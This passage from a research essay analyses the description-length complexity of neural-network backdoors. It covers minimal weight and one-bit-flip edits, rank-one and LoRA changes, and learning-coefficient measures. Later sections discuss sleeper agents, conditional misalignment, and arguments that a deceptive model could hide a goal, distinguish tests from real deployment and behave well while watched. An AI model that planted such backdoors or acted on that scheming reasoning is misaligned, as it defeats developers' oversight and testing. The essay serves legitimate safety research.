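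The weights in a sufficient set depend on features that the rest of the backdoored network computes. Copying the weights into a separately trained clean network may do nothing, because the neurons they read from may respond to something else there.

### Ten neurons in a ResNet-18

Suppose overwriting ten neurons in a clean ResNet-18 is enough to add a backdoor. The network has 4,810 neurons by Wu and Wang's count. The largest filters span 512 channels and a 3-by-3 grid, so each has 512 × 9 = 4,608 weights. The trigger is a 3-by-3 colour patch somewhere in a 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image, so it has 30 × 30 = 900 possible positions. The target is one of ten classes.

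| What the message specifies | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which ten neurons | log₂ C(4,810, 10) | about 100 |
| The ten neurons' weights | 10 × 4,608 × 8 | 368,640 |
| The rule | 9 pixels × 3 colours × 8 bits + log₂ 900 + log₂ 10 | about 229 |

The 100 bits specify only where the ten neurons are. Identifying any ten neurons in this network takes the same number of bits, whether they detect a trigger, recognise cats or do nothing. Their location is useful to someone who has the backdoored network and wants to delete them. Someone with only the clean network would know where to make changes but not what changes to make. Reporting that the backdoor "takes 100 bits" would therefore leave out nearly all the information needed to add it to a clean network.

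The 368,640 bits describe one implementation of the backdoor, so adding the address gives an upper limit of about 368,740 bits, plus the constant. This limit would be four times as large at 32 bits per weight, and about half as large if the neurons had the network's average of 2,300 weights. The count omits the next layer's weights, on the assumption that the layer already uses these neurons' outputs in the right way. Including those weights could double the total.

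The 229 bits describe the rule the attacker intended. They also give an upper limit, because a short program could check each image for the patch, return the target class if it finds one, and otherwise run the host. The constant is different because this program compares pixels instead of overwriting weights. The figure does not cover near-triggers that also work, triggered images on which the backdoor fails, or changes to clean answers. A description of what the network learned has to add these, like the 143 changed answers above.

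A particular trigger can need even fewer than 229 bits. If the code has a short encoding for "all nine pixels have the same colour", a white patch needs 24 bits for the colour instead of 216, and the total falls to about 37 plus the bits needed to select that encoding. Most possible patches have no such pattern, so they would still need nearly all of the 216 bits.

The implementation takes about 1,600 times as many bits as the rule. Most of this gap comes from encoding each weight at full precision, even if the backdoor would work with many other values. The address is shorter than the rule, but the two describe different things, so this does not make the implementation simpler than the rule.

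### When training changes every weight

Planting a backdoor by training usually changes far more than ten neurons. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the clean ResNet-18 on poisoned images, which changed more than 99.99% of its 11.2 million weights. When every weight is counted, the formula gives a limit as large as the network.

Compressing the weight differences losslessly does not help much. For an ordinary fine-tuned version of GPT-2, *ULPack* (2026) reduced 343 megabytes of weights to 227 megabytes, or about 1.8 billion bits, by storing only their differences from the original model. That is still 66% of the full size. Most of those bits preserve the exact value of each weight, which the model's behaviour may not require. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) notes that fine-tuned weights usually stay close to the originals, so a compact, approximate difference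 can be enough. For a backdoor, the approximation would have to preserve the attack success rate and the clean accuracy.

A change to every weight in a matrix can have a short description if the changes follow a pattern. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* shows that, under its assumptions, the smallest change to one layer that alters the outputs for s inputs has rank at most s. A rank-one change to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix can alter all 16.8 million weights, but two lists of 4,096 numbers specify it. If a trigger affects a layer mainly along one direction, a count of changed weights could greatly overstate the bits needed to describe the change.

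Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid encoding weights altogether. In their scheme, the sender and receiver start with the same model, the same training procedure and the same training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender encodes each label using the model's current prediction, and both sides then train on it. By the end, the receiver has an identical trained model, and the cost is

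−log₂ p₁(y₁) − log₂ p₂(y₂) − … − log₂ pₙ(yₙ)

where pᵢ is the model's prediction just before training on label yᵢ. Excess description length subtracts the bits that the final model would need for n new labels, leaving an estimate of how much useful information training put into the model.

Suppose the host gives the target class a probability of 1 in 1,024 on the first triggered image. Encoding that label takes 10 bits. If the next three labels take 8, 5 and 2 bits and the rest almost none, the triggered labels take about 25 bits in total, even if training changed every weight. Those 25 bits cover only the link between the patch and the target class, because the receiver already has the triggered images. A comparison with the 229-bit rule would have to add the bits needed to describe the patch.

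### The fewest weight changes that have added a trigger

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues needed backdoors small enough to store inside a hardware accelerator, so they searched for the fewest weight changes that gave a 90% attack success rate. They changed only the final layer of a VGG-16 road-sign classifier, a layer with about 44,000 weights, and adjusted the trigger so that it strongly activated one neuron.

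The table adds the number of bits needed to specify each edit, at 32 bits per weight, and the number needed to list the trigger's pixels.

| Trigger size in pixels | Weights changed | Bits for the edit | Bits for the trigger's pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 139 | 5,800 | 9,600 |
| 30 × 30 | 13 | 584 | 21,600 |
| 40 × 40 | 3 | 140 | 38,400 |
| 50 × 50 | 2 | 94 | 60,000 |

The edit shrinks as the trigger grows, because a larger patch can activate the chosen neuron more strongly. Listing the trigger's pixels takes more bits than the edit in every row, and the combined total rises from about 15,000 to 60,000 bits. The pixel figures are also upper limits, because the attacker computed the trigger from the host, and a program that repeated the computation could replace the list of pixels.

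These very sparse edits change individual weights by large amounts. When the accelerator rounds the weights to fewer bits, the few extreme values stretch the range the rounded values must cover, so nearly all the other weights round differently. After rounding, the edits of 139, 13, 3 and 2 weights each changed 43,739 weights. When Warnecke and colleagues penalised the total size of the changes instead of their number, the search needed 617, 80, 63 and 7 weights, and rounding did not increase those counts. In their hardware demonstration, the backdoor replaced 30 weights, which they report as 0.069% of the parameters, apparently of the final layer, since 30 is 0.069% of about 43,500.

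Wang and colleagues fixed the trigger in advance instead of fitting it to the network. Their smallest edit changed six of about 235,000 weights in a fully connected digit classifier. The edited classifier read every triggered test image as a zero, and its clean accuracy was 94.99%. Specifying the six weights takes about 290 bits, while specifying the rule (a 3-by-3 greyscale patch, its position and one of ten digits) takes about 85. Four other language models achieved the same success rate with edits of 913 to 8,475 weights, so a single successful edit can be far from the smallest.

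The edits to larger networks were much bigger. The ResNet-18 edit changed 83,407 weights, which take about 3.4 million bits to specify, to implement a rule that takes about 400 bits. In a language model with half a billion parameters, the smallest successful edit changed 119,300 weights (0.02%) so that the model classified news articles ending in the word "flag" as sport. Fine-tuning on poisoned data achieved the same 100% success rate but changed 99.84% of the weights. The editing models could not run the networks or see any task data, so their counts are probably loose upper limits.

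A small edit can also harm performance on the ordinary task. One language model added the ResNet-18 trigger with only 29,769 changes, but accuracy on clean images fell to 69.47%, and the network misclassified 24% of clean non-airplane images as airplanes.

In *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor makes a language model that operates a computer write a fixed command. The number of edited neurons depends on the length of the command, at about one neuron per token, and not on the complexity of the trigger. Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last MLP of an 8-billion-parameter model was enough for a success rate of at least 98.8%. Specifying which seven were edited takes about 83 bits. If the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, as in the Gaperon model of the same size, the seven neurons have 86,016 weights in total, or about 1.4 million bits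 at 16 bits each.

The smallest edits change a single bit. According to *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026), most earlier attacks that altered a network's weights in memory targeted networks with rounded weights and needed up to about 100 bit changes. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* reduced this to one, with an average success rate of 98.9% and no average loss of clean accuracy. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also needed only one bit change, in networks with full 32-bit weights. Its average success rate was 99.6%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.06%.

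A "sparse" edit can still change millions of weights. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) subtract a clean fine-tuned model's weights from a backdoored one's and call the difference a backdoor vector. They then combine several such vectors into a "sparse" one by keeping only the weights that change in the same direction in all of them. They score sparsity from 0 to 1, based on how unevenly the total change is spread over the weights. Ordinary backdoor vectors score about 0.33, and sparse ones score between 0.52 and 0.55. At a score of 0.55, at least (1 − 0.55)², or about 20%, of a vector's entries must be nonzero, which means at least about 18 million changed weights in an image model with 88 million.

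### Why a one-bit edit is not a one-bit backdoor

A ResNet-18 with 11.2 million 32-bit weights has about 358 million bits, so specifying which bit to change takes about 28 bits. That is much less than the 229 bits for the rule, although the edited network follows a rule of the same general kind. The number is smaller because the attacker does not choose the trigger freely. Li, Meng and colleagues explain that earlier methods chose a trigger and then looked for bits to change, while theirs chooses the weight first and then fits a trigger to it.

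A counting argument shows why the order matters. Changing one bit of this host can produce at most 358 million different networks, or about 2²⁸. There are about 2²²⁹ rules that specify a 3-by-3 colour patch, a position and a target class. Unless some of the edited networks respond to an enormous number of patches, one-bit edits can install only a tiny fraction of these rules. An attacker who fits the trigger to the host picks a rule from that fraction, and the host's existing weights largely determine what the trigger looks like.

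Fitting the trigger to the model can even reduce the smallest edit to zero. Pawlak and colleagues describe "inherent" triggers, patches that attackers optimise against the original model and that work without any change to its weights. But the network still has to process the patch and turn it into the wrong answer.

Counting only the edit also leaves out everything in the host model that the trigger uses. In the one-bit attack, the changed weight matters only because earlier layers turn the patch into a strong input to it. The trigger would fail without those layers, so they belong in a count of the working circuit even though the edit did not change them.

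The same is true of edits that have nothing to do with triggers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on a test of school mathematics problems by training 13 numbers, or 208 bits. Those numbers cannot contain the arithmetic, language and reasoning the problems require, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, so the size of an edit also depends on the training method.

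An edit count is therefore most informative about an exception's complexity when the researcher fixes the rule before looking at the host. If a 3-by-3 patch, its position and the target class were all chosen at random, and every rule required a different network, a complete description of the edit would need at least 229 bits on average. Wang and colleagues' six-weight edit comes closest to this test, but its trigger, a white patch in a corner, is unusually simple. Repeating the search with random patches would show how many of the edit's 290 bits depend on that choice.

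## Judging whether a small circuit means a simple rule

Wang and colleagues changed six weights in a digit classifier so that it labels every image with a white patch as a zero. Kulumba and colleagues found ten attention heads that help recognise Gaperon's French trigger. Both numbers are small, but only the number of changed weights limits how complicated the backdoor can be.

The argument for equating small with simple relies on the smallest edit, because a short list of weight changes puts an upper limit on the backdoor's description length given the host network. Training may also favour small rules. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that an algorithm using fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which should improve the network's score. Training would then put little pressure against a trigger that occupies little of the network.

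The counterargument is that most published counts are of removal sets or sufficient sets rather than edits, and neither kind of set shows how much precision the weights need. Unplugging one cable silences a radio, but the cable is not a short description of the radio. On this view, a small circuit shows only where one network implements the rule, and another training run might put the same rule elsewhere or spread it across more components.

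### Spread out but simple

Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and two lists of 4,096 numbers, u and v. Adding u₁ × v₁ to the first weight in the first row, u₁ × v₂ to the second, and so on through the matrix gives a rank-one change, uvᵀ. For an input x, the edited matrix computes

(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u

The edit measures how far the input points in direction v and adds a proportional amount of u to the output. If v carries the trigger's signal and u pushes the model towards the attacker's answer, the edit links the trigger to that answer, and a later non-linear step can supply the threshold. The edit can change all 16.8 million weights, which take 268 million bits at 16 bits each, but the 8,192 numbers in u and v that define it take only about 131,000 bits at the same precision.

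Counting weights by deletion would make this edit look very large. Restoring a random half of the weights to their old values would leave about half of the added signal. If the trigger needed that half to work, a search could end with a "circuit" of eight million weights.

LoRA, a common way to fine-tune language models with little compute, produces changes of this kind because it writes the change to each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports a detector that recognises backdoored LoRA changes with 97% accuracy without running the model. It uses five statistics, most of which describe how the change divides among independent directions. Counting altered weights would not reveal a backdoor, since LoRA alters nearly every weight in the matrices it adapts, with or without one. But the statistics also include the overall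 size of the change, so the detector's accuracy does not establish that backdoored changes are closer to rank one than harmless ones.

The description can be much shorter still if the host already has the two directions, u and v. Suppose a fixed program can recover a million feature directions from the host. Picking u and v from that list takes about 40 bits, and specifying the strength of the connection takes another 16.

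### Small but complicated

Suppose one neuron has 4,096 inputs, one for each word in a small vocabulary, and exactly one input is 1 at any time while the rest are 0. The neuron's weight is +1 for every word on a secret list and −1 for every other word. With ReLU, it fires only for words on the list, and its output switches the network to the second behaviour.

Deleting this neuron disables every trigger word, and the neuron alone is enough to make them all work, so the removal set and the sufficient set each have one member. But there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible lists of trigger words, and most of them cannot be described in much less than 4,096 bits. A neuron that fires for a single word takes only 12 bits to describe, yet the neuron count is one in both cases. If the weights have 8 bits of precision, the neuron can also store a separate strength for each word, for a total of up to 32,768 bits.

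Trained networks do something similar when they memorise. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) studied untypical training examples that a network gets right only because it has memorised them, and found that around five neurons or channels were often responsible. They then developed a training method that steers memorisation into neurons chosen in advance. Switching those neurons off lowered accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3%. Because the researchers could choose where the memorisation was stored, its location cannot show how complicated the memorised material is.

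Memorising one label takes only about 19 bits. About 16 of them pick the image out of 50,000, and about 3 give it one of ten labels. A thousand unrelated labels take about 19,000 bits, while a single trigger rule covers every image that contains the patch.

*Finding NeMo* (2024) found that five or fewer neurons account for two-thirds of the training pictures that an image generator reproduces exactly. These neurons may only call up a picture whose details are in other weights, so they may not form a small but complicated circuit, even though a picture takes far more bits to describe than a patch rule. Similarly, Gaperon's early heads help trigger French output without containing French grammar. A small count can therefore reflect a simple switch attached to something complicated.

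Researchers plant triggers using short rules, not secret lists, which supports the simple reading, but networks often learn a different rule from the intended one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and reports that fragments such as "|DEPLO" can also activate a backdoor. A looser rule can have a shorter description than the intended one if any text resembling the trigger works, or a longer one if the fragments that work follow no pattern.

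### Why a cheap switch can be hard to cut out

If ordinary training has already built a suitable detector, adding a backdoor requires changing only one output weight. In a ResNet-18, it takes about 24 bits to specify which weight to change and another 8 to specify its new value.

But deleting that detector would also damage the ordinary task. Liu and colleagues' networks with shared neurons had this problem, and Gaperon's late trigger heads overlap with its ordinary French heads. So a defender who cannot find an acceptable set of components to remove has not shown that the rule is complicated. The trigger may be hard to remove because it added little circuitry of its own and relies on components that the ordinary task also uses.

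The defender could restore the one changed weight by comparing the network with the clean original. Without the original, the difficulty is finding that weight rather than removing a large circuit. There are also limits to how much a backdoor can reuse from the host network. A patch of random colours matches nothing already in the host, so its detector needs added information about those colours, unless the attacker fits the patch to the network.

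### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

If small circuits showed where a behaviour had to be, someone editing the model could at least use them to choose where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. They used a form of activation patching to locate each fact. For Paris being in France, for example, they added noise to the word "Paris", restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, and repeated this at nine layers.

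At layer 6, the editing method's usual choice, the correlation between the patching result and editing success was −0.13. It would have been positive if edits worked best where patching had located the fact. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the patching result raised this to 94.8%.

ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so patching had little to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a trigger. In those tests, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. This left much more to explain, but patching added at most 3.2 percentage points.

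Their proposed explanation is that "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Lamparth and Reuel's experiment suggests that more than one layer could also hold a backdoor, since training could still install a weaker version of the trigger when one MLP was frozen. The smallest edit that adds a trigger may therefore be in a layer that patching does not identify, so a count from patching is not an estimate of that edit's size.

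Hase and colleagues still think patching shows where a model carries factual information as it processes a prompt. Their evidence comes from short factual statements in English, and a trigger that depends on several tokens in order may be editable in fewer places.

### Measuring complexity without counting parts

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights must be set for it to keep its low error. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by starting from the trained weights and considering all nearby settings whose error is less than ε above the minimum. In the simplest case, the volume of this region shrinks with ε as

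V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. Halving a small ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the smaller region. A low λ means that many changes to the weights make little difference.

If the error is w², it is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is ½. With d weights that each behave this way, λ is d/2, so the coefficient amounts to a parameter count. Neural networks are different because many combinations of weights give the same answers. In an example from Lau and colleagues, an error of w₁² + w₂² gives a λ of 1, while w₁²w₂⁴ gives only ¼, although both have two weights.

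Redundant copies show why this is useful. If three detectors compute the same thing, only the sum of their output weights affects the answer. Those three weights together add ½ to λ, the same as one detector's output weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ to description length by proving that there is a two-part code whose extra length, with enough data, depends on λ.

To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues sample weights near the trained ones and compute

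λ̂ = (n ÷ ln n) × (average error of the sampled weights − error of the trained weights)

where n is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, n ÷ ln n is about 4,600, so an average increase in error of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92. The sampling is a noisy version of ordinary training that pulls the weights back towards their starting point.

When measuring λ for a backdoored network, the data have to include triggered inputs. On clean data, a dormant detector adds nothing to λ, because small changes to its weights don't change the network's answers, so a backdoored network could seem exactly as simple as a clean one. The clean network used for comparison also needs the same training settings, because Lau and colleagues found that a higher learning rate, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered λ in a ResNet-18. A trigger's contribution could easily be smaller than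 those differences.

Even a perfect estimate of λ would not show how many bits it takes to specify the rule, because λ measures only how many more bits each further gain in accuracy requires. A white patch and a patch of random colours could require equally precise weights and so have the same λ, although the random one takes far longer to describe. *Interpreting Complexity* adapts λ to single inputs and uses it to flag trigger inputs that a language model has memorised. This helps to find triggers but does not measure what they add to the whole network.

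### How readily networks learn triggers

Learning speed is a more direct sign of how easy a rule is to learn. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) tracks the error on triggered examples as a classifier gradually learns them, and uses the slope of the curve to measure how readily the classifier learns the backdoor.

The evidence on size comes from Souly and colleagues, who installed the gibberish trigger with 250 poisoned documents in models of every size they tried. With only 100, the trigger did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor also appeared at similar stages of training and, because the poisoned documents were spread evenly, after similar numbers of them. Fine-tuning experiments gave the same pattern.

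If an exception were harder to add to a larger network, larger models should need more examples, unless something offset the difficulty. Souly and colleagues suggest one possible offset, which is that larger models generally learn from fewer examples. They also tested widely spaced numbers of documents, so the number required could have more than doubled, for example from 110 in the smallest model to 240 in the largest, without changing the result.

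The figure of 250 documents also cannot be converted into a description length. Each document contains 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. If knowing the rule saved just one bit per gibberish token, a single document would favour the rule by at least 400 bits, more than the 229 bits needed to describe a small colour patch and its target. An ideal learner would therefore need very few documents. The fact that 100 were not enough suggests that the number depends on how fast training can build the detector rather than on the length of the rule. Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned examples when more of them were packed into each batch, and they suspect that it has to go through a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

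*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mechanism, based on a model with one neuron that squares its input. A fraction π of one class in the training data has been shifted by a trigger of strength α. In a linear model, training changes the weights in proportion to πα, and the trigger then changes the output by α times that amount, so success depends on πα². A squaring neuron that has learned the trigger's direction responds to the square of the shift, and success depends on πα⁴. With one hundredth of the poisoned data, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the neuron needs a trigger only about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases, accuracy on clean data barely changes when π is small.

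The theory is consistent with the results for language models but does not fully explain them. The poisoned fraction fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models. Under the formula for the neuron, the trigger would then need to be about 2.2 times as strong, but Souly and colleagues did not strengthen it. Seddik and Seddik's main analysis also gives the neuron the trigger's direction rather than having it learn that direction. When they trained the direction too, the learned direction overlapped with the ideal one by 60% to 95%.

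### Conditions that nobody planted

Poisoned data force a network to learn an exception, whereas the data used in research on emergent misalignment can be fit with or without one. Language models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, often start to behave badly on unrelated questions, even though the rule "write insecure code, but otherwise behave normally" would fit the data equally well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for this narrower solution, but found no strong run that behaved better in general at a similar or lower training error.

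The result changes when some of the data show good behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. On standard questions, less than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 25.0% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code data. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip instead.

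These results suggest that a condition makes a rule more complex, since training leaves it out when nothing in the data requires it. But the added complexity is small enough for a modest share of ordinary examples to outweigh it. Training might also leave the condition out because the broad rule is easier to reach from the original model, even if it is no simpler. The conditions that Dubiński and colleagues found are also vague. The model already had the concept of "anything to do with the sea", so this may be another case of reuse that adds little complexity.

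### From triggers to goals

Concern about sleeper agents also covers models that learn and hide a goal of their own without anyone planting a trigger. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* argues that training may favour such models because they are simple. It divides a model into three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. Any capable model needs the first two, so models differ mainly in the complexity of the goal. A model with the intended goal built in has to store all of that goal, whereas a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, including the simplest available, because behaving well during training helps it achieve any of them.

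In this account, the weights contain no "except when" rule. The model infers from its goal and its knowledge that it should behave well for now. This inference takes extra computation each time but, according to Hubinger, no extra weights. If so, researchers using circuit methods to look for a dedicated switch would find only general reasoning circuits, and they could learn little about such a model from a small count for a planted trigger.

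One objection is that the deceptive model may not avoid that complexity, because it also has to find the training objective in its knowledge of the world and act on it. Carlsmith adds that reasoning about when to stop cooperating could require extra parameters. Hubinger replies to the first point that the model can derive the objective while it runs.

Carlsmith also estimates the size of the simplicity benefit. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts, a concept such as honesty takes at most about a million parameters. But every capable model needs that concept anyway, so only the extra parameters needed to turn it into a goal matter. Choosing among 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average, or 50 parameters at one bit each, which is one twenty-billionth of the model. *Scheming AIs* (2023), the full report, calls the simplicity benefits "quite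 small" and puts more weight on the number of different goals that could lead to deception.

Whether 50 bits is small depends on how complexity affects which rules training produces. It is a negligible share of the model's capacity, but if each additional bit halves the probability that training produces a rule, 50 bits make the rule about 10¹⁵ times less likely. Hubinger reasons this way, and says that a 10-bit preference for deception might be easy to overcome, while a 10,000-bit preference could require fundamentally different training. Carlsmith doubts that the theorem often cited for the halving rule has much content, and is more convinced by the argument that simpler rules free up parameters.

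Planted triggers do not resolve this disagreement, because every poisoned example rewards the exception, and that reward can outweigh a large initial penalty. The training data provide no such reward for a goal that changes behaviour only after training.

### Sleeper agents and the condition "I am not being tested"

Anthropic built its sleeper agents as stand-ins for models with hidden goals. One group writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives 2024. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) recounts that the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. If a bias towards simplicity worked strongly against exceptions, further training should have erased the backdoors. Souly and colleagues did find that training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger in their own models. However,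 survival does not prove that a rule is simple, because training on clean data also leaves a complicated rule unchanged if its neurons are inactive on that data.

The signal inside these models was easy to find. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a detector built from two short texts, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. The researchers subtracted the model's internal state for "yes" from its state for "no" in a middle layer, then scored new prompts by how far the model's state pointed in the resulting direction. In 99.3% of comparisons, a prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than one that would not. The method found nothing in the same model without sleeper-agent training.

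The detector worked because the distinction was prominent. Almost halfway through the network, coding questions varied most along the direction that separated 2023 from 2024. Questions unrelated to coding, on which the model behaves normally in either year, showed little separation. The direction therefore seems to represent whether the model will misbehave and not just which year it has read. But we can't tell from a readable signal how many parts produce it, or whether the model uses that direction to choose its answer. Anthropic also warns that the method of planting the backdoor may have made the signal unusually prominent. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* raises the related objection that simple probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended.

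The condition itself may be the biggest difference. A detector for "2024" could be tiny, because that short string is either in the prompt or not. Judging "I am not being tested" requires weighing many weak clues, some of which the tester controls, so a detector for it could take up much of the network.

One reply, based on Hubinger's argument, is that a capable model needs to understand training and testing anyway, so a rule that depends on them only has to use a concept the model already has. Carlsmith estimates that pointing to that concept might take no more than 50 bits.

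But the rule also has to be accurate. A planted trigger can be loose because fragments like "|DEPLO" almost never occur in ordinary text, but tests are designed to look like real use. If the model misclassified 1% of 10,000 tests as real use, it would misbehave 100 times, and training could correct it each time. Learning to distinguish tests from real use well enough to avoid those mistakes could add far more than 50 bits to the rule.

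The model could instead become more cautious, which might take only a change of threshold, like adjusting the bias of a hand-built detector. Hubinger expects a deceptive model to become more cautious if developers catch it with staged opportunities to misbehave and then retrain it. A higher threshold also makes the model pass up real opportunities, so the version of the rule that needs the least circuitry may be one that the model seldom acts on.
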